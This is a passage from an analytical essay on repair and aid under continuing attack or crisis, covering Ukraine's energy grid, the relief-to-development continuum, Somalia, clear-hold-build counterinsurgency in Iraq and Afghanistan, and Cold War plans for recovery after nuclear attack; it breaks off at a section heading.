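The estimate was out of date when it appeared on 23 February 2026 because it left out the strikes of January and February, when Kyiv suffered some of its worst blackouts. Urgent energy repairs for 2026 were supposed to cost $4.9 billion, but by October Pavlenko expected $6–7 billion. Donors still need a figure, and while losses continue, an assessment repeated every year with a stated cut-off date is more useful than a final count. But the ten-year total covers rebuilding after the attacks stop, and some of the equipment that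 crews install this winter will be damaged and counted in a later assessment.

### What limits an air campaign

Every attack uses up some of the attacker's resources. In Europe the Allies lost about 158,000 airmen and some 40,000 aircraft, including aircraft damaged beyond repair, and Britain devoted 40% to 50% of its war production to its air forces. The bombers that flew 6,552 sorties to Leuna could not attack other targets on those days. Russia likewise has to build each missile and drone, and a weapon that hits a substation in Odesa cannot be used against Kyiv. In one week of November 2026, Ukraine's energy ministry counted 116 targeted attacks and 161 incidents of damage, down from 128 and 219 the week before. A defender who makes each strike less effective, or increases the number of targets, forces the attacker to use more resources for the same result.

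Attackers also operate from places that the defender can find. Allied fighters wore down the German air force partly by attacking its airfields, and Zelensky says in cash.ch's *Selenskyj* that Ukraine is extending its drones' range into western Siberia. Such strikes can directly reduce the rate of damage, which repair cannot do.

Finally, people can end a campaign by winning, losing or reaching an agreement. Agreements are possible because the attackers have something to gain or lose, but such agreements are hard to enforce. In October 2026 Donald Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine. Kyiv says it held back at first, but Zelensky counted 76 Russian attacks on energy sites in the following week. Ukraine then resumed its own strikes.

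People repairing under attack rarely know when the attacks will end, but they can change their priorities if they think they know. For most of 1944, Germany took nitrogen from farmers to make explosives. A few weeks before the surrender, its armaments minister, Albert Speer, decided the war was lost and sent nitrogen back to the farms so that there would be a crop the following year.

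## Complex emergencies and the continuum from relief to development

Ukraine's government can direct repair crews, sign for loans and tell donors which transformers it needs. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and for years nobody could do those things for the whole country. Aid officials call such a situation a complex emergency, meaning a humanitarian crisis with several causes, usually including war and the breakdown of authority. In 1993 the UN counted 26 complex emergencies, affecting 59 million people. Aid agencies approached them with their own phase model, the continuum from relief to development.

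### Relief, then rehabilitation, then development

Under the continuum, relief agencies first keep people alive with food, water and medicine. Rehabilitation programmes then replace seed and tools, and reopen clinics and roads. Finally, development agencies lend money and give advice to a government that will eventually run everything itself.

*Links between relief, rehabilitation and development in the tsunami response* (Buchanan-Smith and Fabbri, 2005) traces the idea of a relief-to-development continuum to the African food crises of the 1980s. Humanitarian aid grew from less than 2% of official development assistance in 1988 to 6% by 1991 and about 10% by the end of the 1990s (Gómez and Kawaguchi, 2016, *The Continuum of Humanitarian Crises Management*). In 1991 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea, calling for "a smooth transition from relief to rehabilitation and development".

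Institutional rivalry also contributed to interest in the continuum. According to Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Upsurge of Interest in the 'Relief-Development Continuum'* (1994), some of the new relief money came out of development budgets, so development officials began asking whether relief could also build roads and train people. The UN Development Programme had lost influence to a new UN department for humanitarian affairs, and promoting the continuum helped it regain some.

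Margaret Buchanan-Smith and Simon Maxwell made the best-known case for linking relief and development in 1994. They pointed out that emergencies kill people, disrupt development and create a second aid bureaucracy, while development planners often ignore the risk of drought. They argued that if agencies linked relief and development, better development would reduce the need for relief, better relief would contribute to development, and better rehabilitation would ease any transition that remained.

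The idea of a continuum from relief to development works reasonably well for drought in a country with a functioning government. Botswana had declared a drought in 20 of the previous 30 years, and during the 1980s it spent between 14% and 18% of its budget on relief. A government that expects to pay for relief again can hire hungry farmers to build roads instead of handing out food. In Ethiopia, however, the extra cost of such schemes came to at least 40% of the wages.

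Even for drought, a straight line from relief to development is misleading. *Linking Relief and Development* (Ross, Maxwell and Buchanan-Smith, 1994) reports that participants at a workshop on the idea preferred to speak of "ratchets" and "spirals". A family that sells its oxen to buy food cannot plough as much land when the rain returns, so it enters the next drought poorer. Donors fund relief and development from separate budgets, although the family has to feed itself and keep its farm at the same time.

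### What went wrong in wars

Agencies then applied a model based on droughts and floods to civil wars. Harmer and Macrae (2004) explain in *Beyond the continuum* that this assumed wars were short interruptions to steady, state-led development. But southern rebels fought Sudan's government from 1955 to 1972 and again from 1983 to 2005. Buchanan-Smith and Fabbri cite research suggesting that half of all armed conflicts restart within ten years of ending.

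The handover at the end of the continuum also requires someone to take over. Development aid normally goes through a government, but in many wars donors sent relief because they did not want to support the government, which might be corrupt, abusive or a party to the fighting. Reformers spent years trying to close the gap between relief and development budgets with committees and new funds. Harmer and Macrae conclude that the distinction was "not managerial, but political", so better administration could not remove it. Before handing over a clinic, a donor had to decide whether the authorities who would run it were legitimate.

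When foreign agencies bypass a government to feed its people, its rulers have less reason to feed them. Alex de Waal, a researcher on famine in Africa, argued in the 1990s that international agencies take on roles for which they have neither the legitimacy nor the capacity, and so make it harder for national authorities and other local powers to take responsibility for the people they control.

Needs also rose again after agencies had begun to withdraw. Keen's *Aid and Development in the Context of Conflict* (2012) reports that displaced people in Sierra Leone, where civil war began in 1991, received 350 grams of cereal a day in 1992, 300 in 1993 and 200 in 1994 and 1995. At about 3.5 kilocalories a gram, the ration fell from roughly 1,200 kilocalories to 700, a third of the 2,100 a day that relief planners usually allow. The number of displaced people grew throughout. Officials said that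 smaller rations would encourage people to cope for themselves and prevent dependence, but the ways of coping included begging, prostitution and selling vital possessions. Agencies also stopped distributing food at harvest time, and a Catholic Relief Services report linked this to renewed attacks in three districts, since the harvest gave armed men something to steal.

Little evidence supported the fear that relief creates dependency. De Waal found that most people in Darfur did not rely on relief to survive the drought of 1984–85 and would have been foolish to do so. In Sierra Leone the argument also suited donors' limited funding, because they were supplying only a fraction of the food they had promised. Bradbury (2002), in *Normalising the Crisis in Africa*, drew on Sudan, Somalia, Rwanda and Uganda and noted that relief became more "developmental" just as agencies came to accept higher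 levels of distress. A shortage of money may have caused both trends, but either way people in long wars got less food.

### People who profit from the crisis

The continuum assumes that everyone with power wants the emergency to end. Duffield's *Complex emergencies and the crisis of developmentalism* (1994), an early challenge to this assumption, argued that ideas about development could not explain a permanent emergency, and that Western institutions were adapting to political crises in poorer countries instead of resolving them. In the war zones he studied, Duffield saw new social and economic groups, often predatory, that lived off the disorder. David Keen, a scholar of complex emergencies, describes war as an alternative system of "profit, power and protection".

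His main example is the famine in southern Sudan in the late 1980s, which killed perhaps half a million people. Militias backed by the government raided cattle and destroyed crops in areas that supported the rebels. Families then had to sell their remaining animals cheaply and buy grain at very high prices, and army officers and traders profited from both. The officers and traders managed to limit the distribution of relief. When food did get through, grain prices tended to fall sharply.

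A merchant may obstruct a food convoy because relief grain would reduce his profit from the famine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cow normally trades for ten sacks of grain but for only two during the famine. A merchant with ten sacks can buy five cows and exchange them for 50 sacks when prices recover, a gain of 40. If relief grain arrives and a cow trades for five sacks, he can buy only two cows, worth 20 sacks later, and his gain falls by three-quarters to 10.

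Cutting rations to encourage self-reliance had the opposite effect, pushing displaced people into badly paid work for others. A 1997 study of Sudan, which Keen quotes, found merchants, local authorities and the national government "at the forefront of continuum thinking". They could use the agencies' own language of self-reliance to press for an early end to relief.

People in a conflict may also try to control aid or profit from it. In Keen's account, governments decide where it goes. During the Ethiopian famine of the mid-1980s, Tigray, a centre of rebellion, had about a third of the people affected but received about a twentieth of the relief food, so a hungry person there got roughly a tenth as much as one elsewhere. In Sudan, trains carrying relief also carried military supplies to government garrisons. In Sierra Leone, some of the soldiers guarding aid convoys attacked them, and people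 suspected that the capital's elite was in no hurry to end a war that kept rents high and brought in aid.

Armed groups gain most from aid when they can sell to the agencies. Enough food aid lowers the price of the food that profiteers hoard, but trucking contracts, office rents and payments to guards add to their income. These payments continue only while the emergency lasts.

The earlier formula for repair under continuing damage can show the effect of capture. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the hazard alone destroys 25% of working function a month and that looted supplies add half a unit of damage for every unit of repair.

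| Repair rate (per month) | Function settles at, with no capture | Function settles at, with capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 80% | 57% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

When aid is captured, no amount of it raises the system above two-thirds of full function. More aid is still better than less at every level, and stopping it reduces function to zero. The case for withdrawal therefore depends on assuming that looted aid does lasting harm. A militia that trades looted food for rifles still has the rifles the next year, and if aid has prolonged a war that would otherwise have ended, the later losses could exceed the early gains.

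It is hard to establish that profiteering prolonged any given war. The case studies provide good evidence that particular people profited and obstructed relief, but they don't show how much longer the fighting lasted as a result. Wars also have causes other than profit, and those in Sierra Leone and Angola both ended in 2002 although many people had made money from them. Keen himself thinks that aid can reduce violence in some circumstances. Militias in western Sudan found it easier to recruit cattle herders whom relief efforts had neglected in the drought of 1984–85. In Liberia in the late 1990s, aid agencies agreed on common terms, which made it harder for armed groups to play them off against each other.

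### Doing both at once

By the mid-1990s, critics had discredited the idea that relief leads in a straight line to development. The most common replacement was the "contiguum", which means doing relief, rehabilitation and development at the same time, in whatever mixture people need. A health agency might treat starving children in one district and train nurses in the next, then swap the two if the front line moved. This resembles the South African expand-contract model described earlier.

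Agencies accepted the idea much more readily than they changed their budgets. The European Commission adopted the linear version in 1996, with a footnote conceding that "contiguum" might be a better word. Mosel and Levine (2014), in *Remaking the case for linking relief, rehabilitation and development*, found that agencies had put the idea into practice only to a very limited extent. Relief had changed somewhat, for example by giving cash instead of food, but development aid had changed less and was often missing altogether, which left relief workers with nothing to link their work to. Maxwell, Webb and colleagues (2010), in *Fit for purpose?*, reached a similar conclusion about food programmes. They found that experts had long dismissed the continuum as a concept, but that nobody had really replaced it as a way of organising programmes, with the partial exception of Ethiopia.

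Development agencies moved into war zones in larger numbers, for reasons that troubled many relief workers. In late 2003 the World Bank had more than 80 projects worth $5.5 billion in 13 countries affected by conflict, nearly as much as all governments had spent on humanitarian aid in 2001. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western governments increasingly treated poverty and weak states as sources of terrorism, and expected aid to help with security. Harmer and Macrae thought this might benefit neglected countries such as Afghanistan, but warned that donors would allocate money according to their strategic interests rather than need.

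They also thought that linking relief to development could endanger relief. Relief workers need every side to believe they are neutral, but building up a state during a civil war helps one side against the other. Bombers attacked the UN's offices in Baghdad in August 2003 and the Red Cross's in October. Afterwards, many humanitarian agencies tried to distance themselves from reconstruction and from the donors' armies. An agency that builds a road for the government may lose access to a hungry village behind rebel lines.

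The current version of the idea is the humanitarian-development-peace "nexus". It took shape around the World Humanitarian Summit in Istanbul in 2016, and the donor committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommended it in 2019. Agencies are supposed to analyse a crisis together, agree on results to aim for over several years, and include work to prevent or end the fighting. Longer plans suit long crises better than yearly relief projects do. But Gómez and Kawaguchi found in 2016 that reviews of 25 years of similar efforts reported little progress and no agreement on what the continuum meant. Adding peace also makes it harder for agencies to stay neutral. Any agency that works on peace needs a view about who should hold power, and its food convoys may have to pass through checkpoints run by people it has judged unfavourably.

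### What counts as a protracted crisis

A protracted crisis is one that lasts for years and leaves many people at risk of hunger, disease or violence. FAO's *The State of Food Insecurity in the World 2010* (2010) turned this into a test, and a country had to meet all three of its criteria:

1. FAO's early-warning system had listed the country as needing outside help with a crisis in at least 8 of the years 2001–2010, or at least 12 of the years 1996–2010.
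2. Humanitarian aid had made up at least 10% of the official aid it received since 2000.
3. It was on FAO's list of low-income countries that cannot produce or buy enough food.

Twenty-two countries qualified in 2010. On average, 37% of their people were undernourished, almost three times the share in other developing countries, excluding China and India. Sri Lanka was not on the list, despite a long civil war, because it had been in crisis for only seven of the ten years. Uganda was included although only its north and north-east were affected.

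The second criterion, the humanitarian share of aid, partly measures what donors do. If they dislike a government and stop its development aid, the share rises even if hunger does not. The share was 64% in Somalia and 62% in Sudan, compared with about 10% worldwide. FAO's *Analysis of aid flows to countries in protracted crisis* found that 14 of the 22 countries received less development aid per head in 2006–08 than the average for the least developed countries.

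FAO also reported that undernourishment was higher in countries that had been in crisis for longer. Part of that link comes from the method, since a food agency compiled the list of crises, and hunger may itself prolong a crisis. The finding still fits *Constraints to addressing food insecurity in protracted crises* (Maxwell, Russo and Alinovi, 2011). The paper argues that the standard approach to chronic hunger, which is to develop agriculture and add relief when there is a shock, relies on assumptions that do not fit protracted crises. It also argues that these crises differ enough to need separate treatment.

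FAO uses a graph of quality of life to show how a protracted crisis differs from the usual picture of a disaster. In the usual picture, quality of life rises, falls when disaster strikes, then starts rising again. In a protracted crisis, it fluctuates at a low level for years, so an agency that waits for recovery to begin before investing may wait indefinitely. Choosing where to invest is also hard. Rebuilding ministries may strengthen one side in the war, but supporting herders, markets and local councils does not address the collapse of the state.

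### Appeals that shrink to fit

The UN raises money for emergencies through yearly appeals, but few of these emergencies end within a year. According to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, the average length of a crisis with an active UN-coordinated appeal rose from four years in 2005 to seven in 2017, so people in such a crisis may depend on seven separate funding rounds.

People usually judge these appeals by the share that donors pay. That share can mislead, because agencies tend to request what they think they can deliver, or what donors might give. In 2001 the appeal for the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported 16 million people in need of food and sought money to feed 1.4 million. Full funding would have reached about one in eleven of those in need, and donors covered only 17–38% of what the country's appeals requested in 2000–02. Keen objects that the practice hides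 the obstacles to aid as well as the hunger. For example, agencies that don't plan to feed a district don't find out whether the militia would have let the trucks through.

The cuts of 2025 repeated this on a global scale. The United States, long the largest donor, and several European governments reduced their aid sharply. In June OCHA cut its worldwide request from about $44 billion to a "hyper-prioritised" $29 billion. By December donors had given about $12 billion, the least in a decade, which was 27% of the original request and 41% of the reduced one. By then agencies had reached 25 million fewer people than the year before. For 2026 OCHA asked for $33 billion, including $23 billion it marked as most urgent.

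Helping the worst-off first is defensible when there is not enough aid for everyone, but it ends the attempt to do relief and development together, because programmes that protect herds or train nurses are the easiest to postpone. Families who lose that help then sell their animals, and in a year or two some of them are among the worst-off.

### Somalia

Somalia has had nearly every difficulty described here. War and drought led to a famine in the south in 1992–93. The UN acted as though the country had no institutions of its own, according to Ross and colleagues, while some charities worked with Somali groups in the hospitals and built skills that outlasted the relief. Armed men got a share of the aid in return for protecting convoys. A transitional government formed in 2004 could not extend its authority over much of the country, so agencies still had nobody to hand over to. In 2009 about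 3.2 million people needed immediate food aid, and more than half of them had fled their homes.

At the beginning of 2010, when the Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of southern Somalia, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) suspended aid to the south-central part of the country, citing insecurity. It was also under strong pressure from the US government, one of its main donors, which regarded al-Shabaab as terrorists. That March, a UN monitoring group alleged that contractors, militants and local aid staff were taking up to half of WFP's food, a figure WFP disputed. Agencies feared prosecution under US law if any of their aid reached al-Shabaab, and the group expelled many of them.

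Drought followed, and the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people died between late 2010 and early 2012. International officials mostly blamed the drought and al-Shabaab. Keen accepts that al-Shabaab contributed, but also blames the withdrawal of food and the earlier American and Ethiopian intervention, which removed a government he considers popular and fairly successful. The episode fits the capture formula, since losing nearly all the food was worse than losing half of it to armed men. It also shows the formula's limits, because nobody knows how much stronger al-Shabaab would have become if deliveries had continued.

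Severe droughts returned in 2017 and 2022, but neither led to a declared famine. Donors paid earlier, and agencies sent much of the help as cash to people's mobile phones, which needs no convoy or warehouse. Still, a study estimated that the drought killed 43,000 people in 2022. Most aid went to towns under government control, so people in al-Shabaab's territory had to walk to it. Many settled in camps run by local "gatekeepers", who control the land and demand a share of what residents receive. In 2023, after a UN investigation found that such diversion of aid was widespread, the European Union temporarily suspended its funding for WFP in Somalia.

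## Reconstruction during insurgency: clear, hold, build

Aid agencies in Somalia could reach hungry people only on terms set by whoever controlled the road. A government with a strong enough army, or a foreign ally with one, can instead drive insurgents out of a town, keep troops there and rebuild it while the war continues nearby. Soldiers call this "clear, hold, build". The United States relied on it in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the hazard was insurgents who lived among the people the projects were meant to help.

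### From Algeria and Malaya to an American manual

David Galula, a French officer, commanded a company in the hills of Algeria in the 1950s. His *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964) sets out eight steps for a chosen area. The army first destroys or expels the main armed groups, then stations enough troops in the villages to stop them returning. The soldiers get to know the residents, control their movements and break up the insurgents' secret political organisation. Villagers elect new local leaders only after this, and those leaders must prove themselves by carrying out practical tasks.

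Robert Thompson, a British official who had helped run the campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, divided the sequence into four stages in *Defeating Communist Insurgency* (1966): clearing, holding, winning and won. He wanted governments to secure their own base areas first and work outwards.

The guerrillas in Malaya had lost by 1960, but Britain had also granted the country independence and forced about half a million people into guarded villages. In Algeria, France won most of the fighting but still had to leave in 1962.

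By 2006 American troops were struggling in Iraq, and the Army had not published a full manual on counterinsurgency for 20 years. *Counterinsurgency* (2006), which the Army and Marine Corps issued jointly as FM 3-24, lists clear-hold-build first among its three example approaches.

| Phase | What happens | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Troops surround and search an area, and kill, capture or drive out the armed insurgents | Soldiers |
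| Hold | Security forces live among the residents, police break up the hidden insurgent network, and officials return | Ideally the country's own army and police |
| Build | Officials reopen government offices, agencies repair infrastructure, and local leaders take charge | Mostly civilians |

The number of phases has varied, as it did with the disaster cycle. The U.S. Army's 2004 interim manual covered only "clear and hold", while a later edition from the U.S. Marine Corps has five phases, from "shape" to "transition".

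Clear-hold-build is a phase model in which each district moves through the phases separately. One district can be electing a council while troops search houses in the next, and a district that insurgents retake goes back to the first phase. The model therefore fits a persistent hazard better than the timetable of Haas, Kates and Bowden, which gave a whole city one position in the sequence.

In each area, building depends on holding. Residents who expect insurgents to punish them will not openly support the government, even if it builds them a good clinic. The phases can overlap, and the U.S. Army suggested starting early on simple jobs such as clearing rubbish and digging wells. But it put protection first, and its conditions for winning an area back included a government presence that residents willingly support.

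Armies work area by area because they have limited troops. FM 3-24 gives 20 security personnel for every 1,000 residents as the usual minimum, so a force of 20,000 can hold an area with a million people. If it moves to another area before local police can replace it, it loses control of the first.

Tal Afar, a city in northern Iraq, is an example of the full sequence. American troops expelled insurgents from it in September 2004 but left few soldiers behind, and by early 2005 insurgents controlled the schools and mosques. That summer an American regiment and Iraqi forces built an eight-foot earth wall around Tal Afar to force all traffic through checkpoints, searched the city house by house, and then stayed. The authorities dismissed or prosecuted abusive police, recruited new ones from a wider mix of communities and, with American help, worked on restoring water, electricity and rubbish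 collection. Residents began to give information about the remaining insurgents, and many families who had fled came back.

FM 3-24 presents Tal Afar as a success, and in 2006 it was one. In March 2007 a truck bomb killed about 150 people in the city, and policemen took part in the revenge killings that followed. The Islamic State held the city from 2014 to 2017.

### Services in return for information

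Soldiers had long believed that rebuilding wins support, but they had no precise account of how. In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011) adapted an economic model of street gangs to explain it. They started from the premise that troops in Iraq could defeat almost any insurgents they could find, and that some residents knew where the insurgents were. A Shia sheikh in Tal Afar made the second point in 2006, telling Sunni colleagues on the city council that the fighters "don't pop up from the ground".

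The government decides how much to spend on local services and on military effort, and the insurgents decide how many attacks to attempt. Both choose at the same time. The residents then see what each side has done and decide whether to share information. They do so if

n < g + v

Here n is how strongly they prefer insurgent rule, g is the value of the services they will get if the government controls the area, and v is the harm they will suffer from insurgent violence if it does not. Information alone does not give the government control, because troops have to act on it. If h is the chance that they do so successfully, then

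chance of government control = h × chance that n < g + v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that n is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. With services worth 2 and violence worth 3, residents share information half the time. If h is 0.6, the government gains control 30% of the time, and raising services to 4 increases that to 42%. But if there are too few troops and h is only 0.1, the same extra services raise it from 5% to 7%. The formula gives one reason why building depends on holding.

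The insurgents decide how much to attack knowing that more attacks do more damage to the government but also give residents a stronger reason to inform. When services improve, residents become more likely to inform, so attacks achieve less and the insurgents do best by attacking less. The model therefore predicts that services reduce violence, most of all where officials know what residents want.

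The model relies on the strong assumptions that residents can inform anonymously and that the government withdraws services from areas it does not control. The second assumption fits how some officers worked. In a 2010 survey of 210 people who could approve such projects in Afghanistan, 61% said they would halt a project if local support for insurgents grew. The basic model also assumes that insurgents attack soldiers but never the projects themselves, which proved badly wrong elsewhere.

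### The result from Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the prediction on 104 Iraqi districts between 2004 and 2008. They focused on about $3 billion that American commanders spent on local projects, nearly all of it through the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP). The United States spent far more on large reconstruction works, but corruption had made the records of that spending suspect.

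Districts with more spending had more attacks, but this did not show that the money did harm, because commanders sent it to places where they expected violence. The researchers therefore tested whether attacks within a district fell when spending there rose. They also allowed for each district's own trend and for the different course of the war in Sunni areas.

"Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?" found no reliable effect of reconstruction spending on attacks in Iraq from 2004 to 2006. From 2007, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year. At the average level of spending, about $10.56 per resident, the estimate implies about 17 fewer attacks, or 29% of the whole-period average of 58.6. That is about $63,000 for each attack prevented, with a margin of error from roughly $37,000 to $210,000.

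Projects costing $50,000 or less reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones. Officers on the spot had more freedom to approve small projects, while larger ones needed a signed agreement with a local official and approval from distant superiors. The other reconstruction programmes spent over six times as much as CERP and showed no reduction in violence.

Also in 2007, the United States sent extra troops, the "surge", and moved many soldiers out of large bases. By May they occupied more than 60 small posts across Baghdad. The result held when the researchers left out Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went, so troop numbers alone probably do not explain it. The change of sides by Sunni leaders in Anbar province, which began in 2006, is harder to rule out, because violence in Sunni areas started falling before American strategy changed nationwide. The statistical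 adjustments reduce this problem, but the money was not assigned at random. The data also cover attacks and spending but not tips, so the study did not observe the exchange of services for information, though it remains the most plausible explanation.

### Where projects attracted attacks

A large development programme in the Philippines allowed a cleaner comparison because the government offered it only to municipalities below a fixed poverty threshold. Those just below and just above the line were about equally poor, so any sharp difference in violence between them probably came from the programme. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) found that the barely eligible municipalities suffered a large increase in casualties. Insurgents started most of the extra incidents, and did so while officials were still preparing the programme, before it could have won anyone over.

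The most likely reason is that the insurgents expected the programme to succeed and weaken their support, so they tried to wreck it. A 2012 draft by Crost and colleagues allowed that they may also have wanted to seize its resources. In the earliest version of the paper, Crost and Johnston found that the rise lasted only as long as the project, and that troops and insurgents suffered about equal casualties.

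Chance affected how the military administered some of its aid in Afghanistan, and Sexton (2016), in *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency*, compared that spending with the timing and location of attacks. Aid reduced insurgent violence only in districts that pro-government forces already controlled, and it caused a significant increase in contested districts. The effect also varied by type of project. Sexton's supplementary analysis found that education projects had no real effect on violence.

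The model can account for both the Iraqi and Afghan findings if we also assume that insurgents can destroy projects. Extra services achieve little where h is low, as it is in a contested district, but this alone does not explain why violence rose. An unguarded, half-built school is an easy target, and burning it shows residents that the government cannot protect them. The timing in the Philippines suggests that officials should not announce a project until they can defend it.

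Wider reviews reach similar conclusions, with less certainty. *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (Zürcher, 2017) covers 19 studies of six kinds of aid, 14 within single countries and five comparing countries. Zürcher concluded that aid in conflict zones is more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and that reductions seem to require a fairly secure area. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, gives his a low confidence rating. The studies average only about three per kind of aid and come mostly from a few wars, so their overall result is a weak guide to any particular project.

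The kind of insurgency may also matter. In 2025 Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov published a field experiment that randomly assigned a programme of village projects to some Afghan villages and not others. According to the American Economic Association, the results suggest that aid can win people over when insurgents depend on local support. Insurgents supplied from outside can anger villagers without losing their supplies, so they attack the projects and intimidate residents. Poulter (2026), in a thesis on how Afghans saw their government, found evidence against the idea that aid wins hearts and minds in Afghanistan at all.

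Aid that is hard to attack may do better. Rebels can burn a school much more easily than they can stop hundreds of small payments. The three researchers who studied the Philippine threshold later examined cash payments to poor families, which officials had assigned to villages at random, and found fewer conflict incidents in the villages that received them.

### Afghanistan: the phases in the wrong order

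The fullest account of clear-hold-build in practice is *Stabilization* (2018), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an independent office that the US Congress set up to audit reconstruction spending. The report covers 2002 to 2017, and most of the $4.7 billion it examines was spent after 2009. By then the United States had decided to send more than 50,000 extra troops, clear the most dangerous districts in the south and east, and limit this surge to 18 months.

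Both decisions went against the U.S. Army's manual, which had advised commanders to expand from a secure base, not to begin with the insurgents' main stronghold, and to expect a long effort. Starting with the worst districts left troops clearing the same ground repeatedly. SIGAR found that creating a new area of government control often meant giving up an old one rather than linking them together. Afghans elsewhere saw few places that had turned against the Taliban and been rewarded for it.

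Commanders and aid officials then tried to make up for lost time by spending money. They spent most in places too dangerous for them to visit, where they did not know which families or factions a contract would favour. The spending often worsened local conflicts, fed corruption and increased support for the insurgents. The danger also kept inspectors away, so these effects were hard to see. The Army had begun calling money a "weapon system" in 2009, and superiors often judged commanders by how much of it they spent.

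Turnover made this worse. American soldiers usually served in Afghanistan for a year or less, and many civilians for about a year, so people left soon after learning how a district worked. A 2021 review by the same inspector general reported that officials called this the "annual lobotomy".

Afghan civil servants faced more danger than the foreigners because they travelled in ordinary cars and slept outside the fortified bases. Few qualified people would take the jobs, so officials lowered hiring standards to fill them. In Marjah, a Taliban-held farming area in Helmand, the American commander Stanley McChrystal promised a "government in a box" to follow the troops in February 2010, but three months later he was calling the area a "bleeding ulcer".

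Village Stability Operations, a programme run by American special forces, began more carefully. Small teams worked with selected villages and helped residents form a local police force. When troops began to withdraw in 2011, commanders used these police to fill the gaps. The force grew from 6,500 in 2011 to 24,000 in 2013 and absorbed some militias without the earlier checks. Insurgents overran some sites. Local strongmen regained control of others, and some of these men now preyed on villagers with official approval.

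The coalition handed the last districts to Afghan control by the end of 2014. John Allen, a former commander there, told SIGAR that the mission had gone "from an end state to an end date". Gains in a district rarely lasted after the foreign troops and civilians who had produced them left, and the Taliban moved back in. The troops had suppressed the insurgency without changing the conditions that let it return, as insecticide does with malaria.

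### Bad execution or a missing government

Defenders of the doctrine can point out that the United States did not really follow it in Afghanistan. The US government began in the wrong places, spent money before it could protect anything, and announced in advance when it would leave. In Iraq, results improved when soldiers moved closer to residents and paid for smaller projects. SIGAR itself reported some successes in Afghanistan, and found that during the withdrawal years projects became smaller and better suited to what residents wanted. It concluded that stabilisation might work better elsewhere if governments learned from these mistakes.

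Supporters can always use this defence, because no army carries out a doctrine perfectly. Kates and his colleagues defended the tenfold rule in New Orleans in a similar way. Some of the mistakes were also predictable, because voters in a distant country rarely support a war for decades, soldiers need to go home, and politicians want results before an election. A method that works only without these pressures is of limited use to the foreign powers most likely to try it.

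Critics argue that the method fails without a legitimate local government, whatever the troops do. SIGAR's findings largely support them. American planners assumed that districts were unstable because the government was absent, but often the problem was how officials behaved. Planners also assumed that residents wanted a wide range of services, although the Taliban had kept order in some places with little more than basic law enforcement. A new road or clinic does not help much if the police chief who arrives with it extorts money at checkpoints. In the model, a predatory government lowers the value of its own services and may make g negative. Project spending then has to offset the harm that officials do before it gives anyone a reason to inform.

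Iraq complicates the critics' case. Violence fell steeply in 2007 and 2008 although many Sunnis distrusted the Shia-led government in Baghdad. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro argued in 2012 that neither the surge nor the Sunni leaders' change of sides would have been enough without the other. Those leaders already had authority in their own communities, and the Americans protected and paid their men. So violence can begin to fall without a national government that people accept, provided that people trust their local leaders and a strong force protects those leaders.

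Security gains needed a legitimate government to last. After American troops left Iraq in 2011, the Iraqi government found jobs for only some of the Sunni fighters who had changed sides, and it arrested or alienated several Sunni politicians. The Islamic State recruited among angry Sunnis and took Mosul in June 2014, when much of the Iraqi army there fled. In Afghanistan, the Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left. The sudden loss of American air support and contractors contributed to the Afghan government's collapse, so the collapse alone does not show that the government lacked legitimacy. But after twenty years of foreign protection, too few Afghans were willing to fight for the state.

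The evidence supports the critics where a foreign army does the clearing, but the doctrine still has some use. It is right to put security before reconstruction, since projects in unguarded places tend to invite attack. It works best where the government already has physical control and some working local administration, as in the districts where SIGAR found success. The government can then use clear-hold-build to extend its reach from places that accept it to neighbouring ones. SIGAR advised against large missions of this kind unless Washington first committed the political will, money and trained staff to do them properly.

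## Cold War plans for recovery after nuclear attack

Cold War planners had to work out how a country might rebuild after a nuclear attack that had not happened. Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979), in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a review for FEMA, report that the US civil defence agency spent more than $17 million on such research between 1963 and 1973. Its models typically assumed a single attack, then calculated what would survive and what people could produce with it.

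### What history suggested

RAND, a research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force, looked for precedents for recovery from nuclear attack. *Disaster and Recovery*, written for RAND by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in 1963, surveys major modern disasters. In a later article for the economics website Econlib, Hirshleifer divided disasters into two kinds. Community-wide disasters leave the rest of the country able to help, and recovery is usually quick, as it was in Hamburg after the firebombing of 1943. Society-wide disasters, such as defeat in total war, threaten the social order on which recovery depends.

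Hirshleifer's main example of a society-wide disaster was Russia after the revolution. Industrial output fell to about 20% of its pre-war level during the civil war. The economy declined further after the Bolsheviks won, because they used the peace to suppress the private trade that had kept it going. When they restored money and allowed some private business in 1921, the economy began to recover almost at once.

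He described how such a collapse develops even without revolutionaries. War makes food scarce, and the government caps its price to keep it affordable. Farmers then send less to the cities, so townspeople turn to barter and the black market or leave for the countryside. Factories lose workers and produce fewer goods that farmers want to buy. If soldiers then seize the crops, farmers have little reason to plant more. In the 1963 survey, Hirshleifer named threats to property and the disruption of monetary exchange as less visible causes of collapse (quoted in the blog post *quotation of the day 3756*, DBx, 2021).

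In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but concluded that history did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. His cases only partly support this, because Germany and Japan rebuilt after the fighting had stopped and with American help. The Black Death, which Hirshleifer (1966) studied in another RAND paper, *Disaster and Recovery*, is a closer precedent for a persistent hazard because plague kept returning. England's population took more than two centuries to regain its earlier level. Unlike nuclear weapons, however, plague left buildings and tools intact.

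### The race between stocks and production

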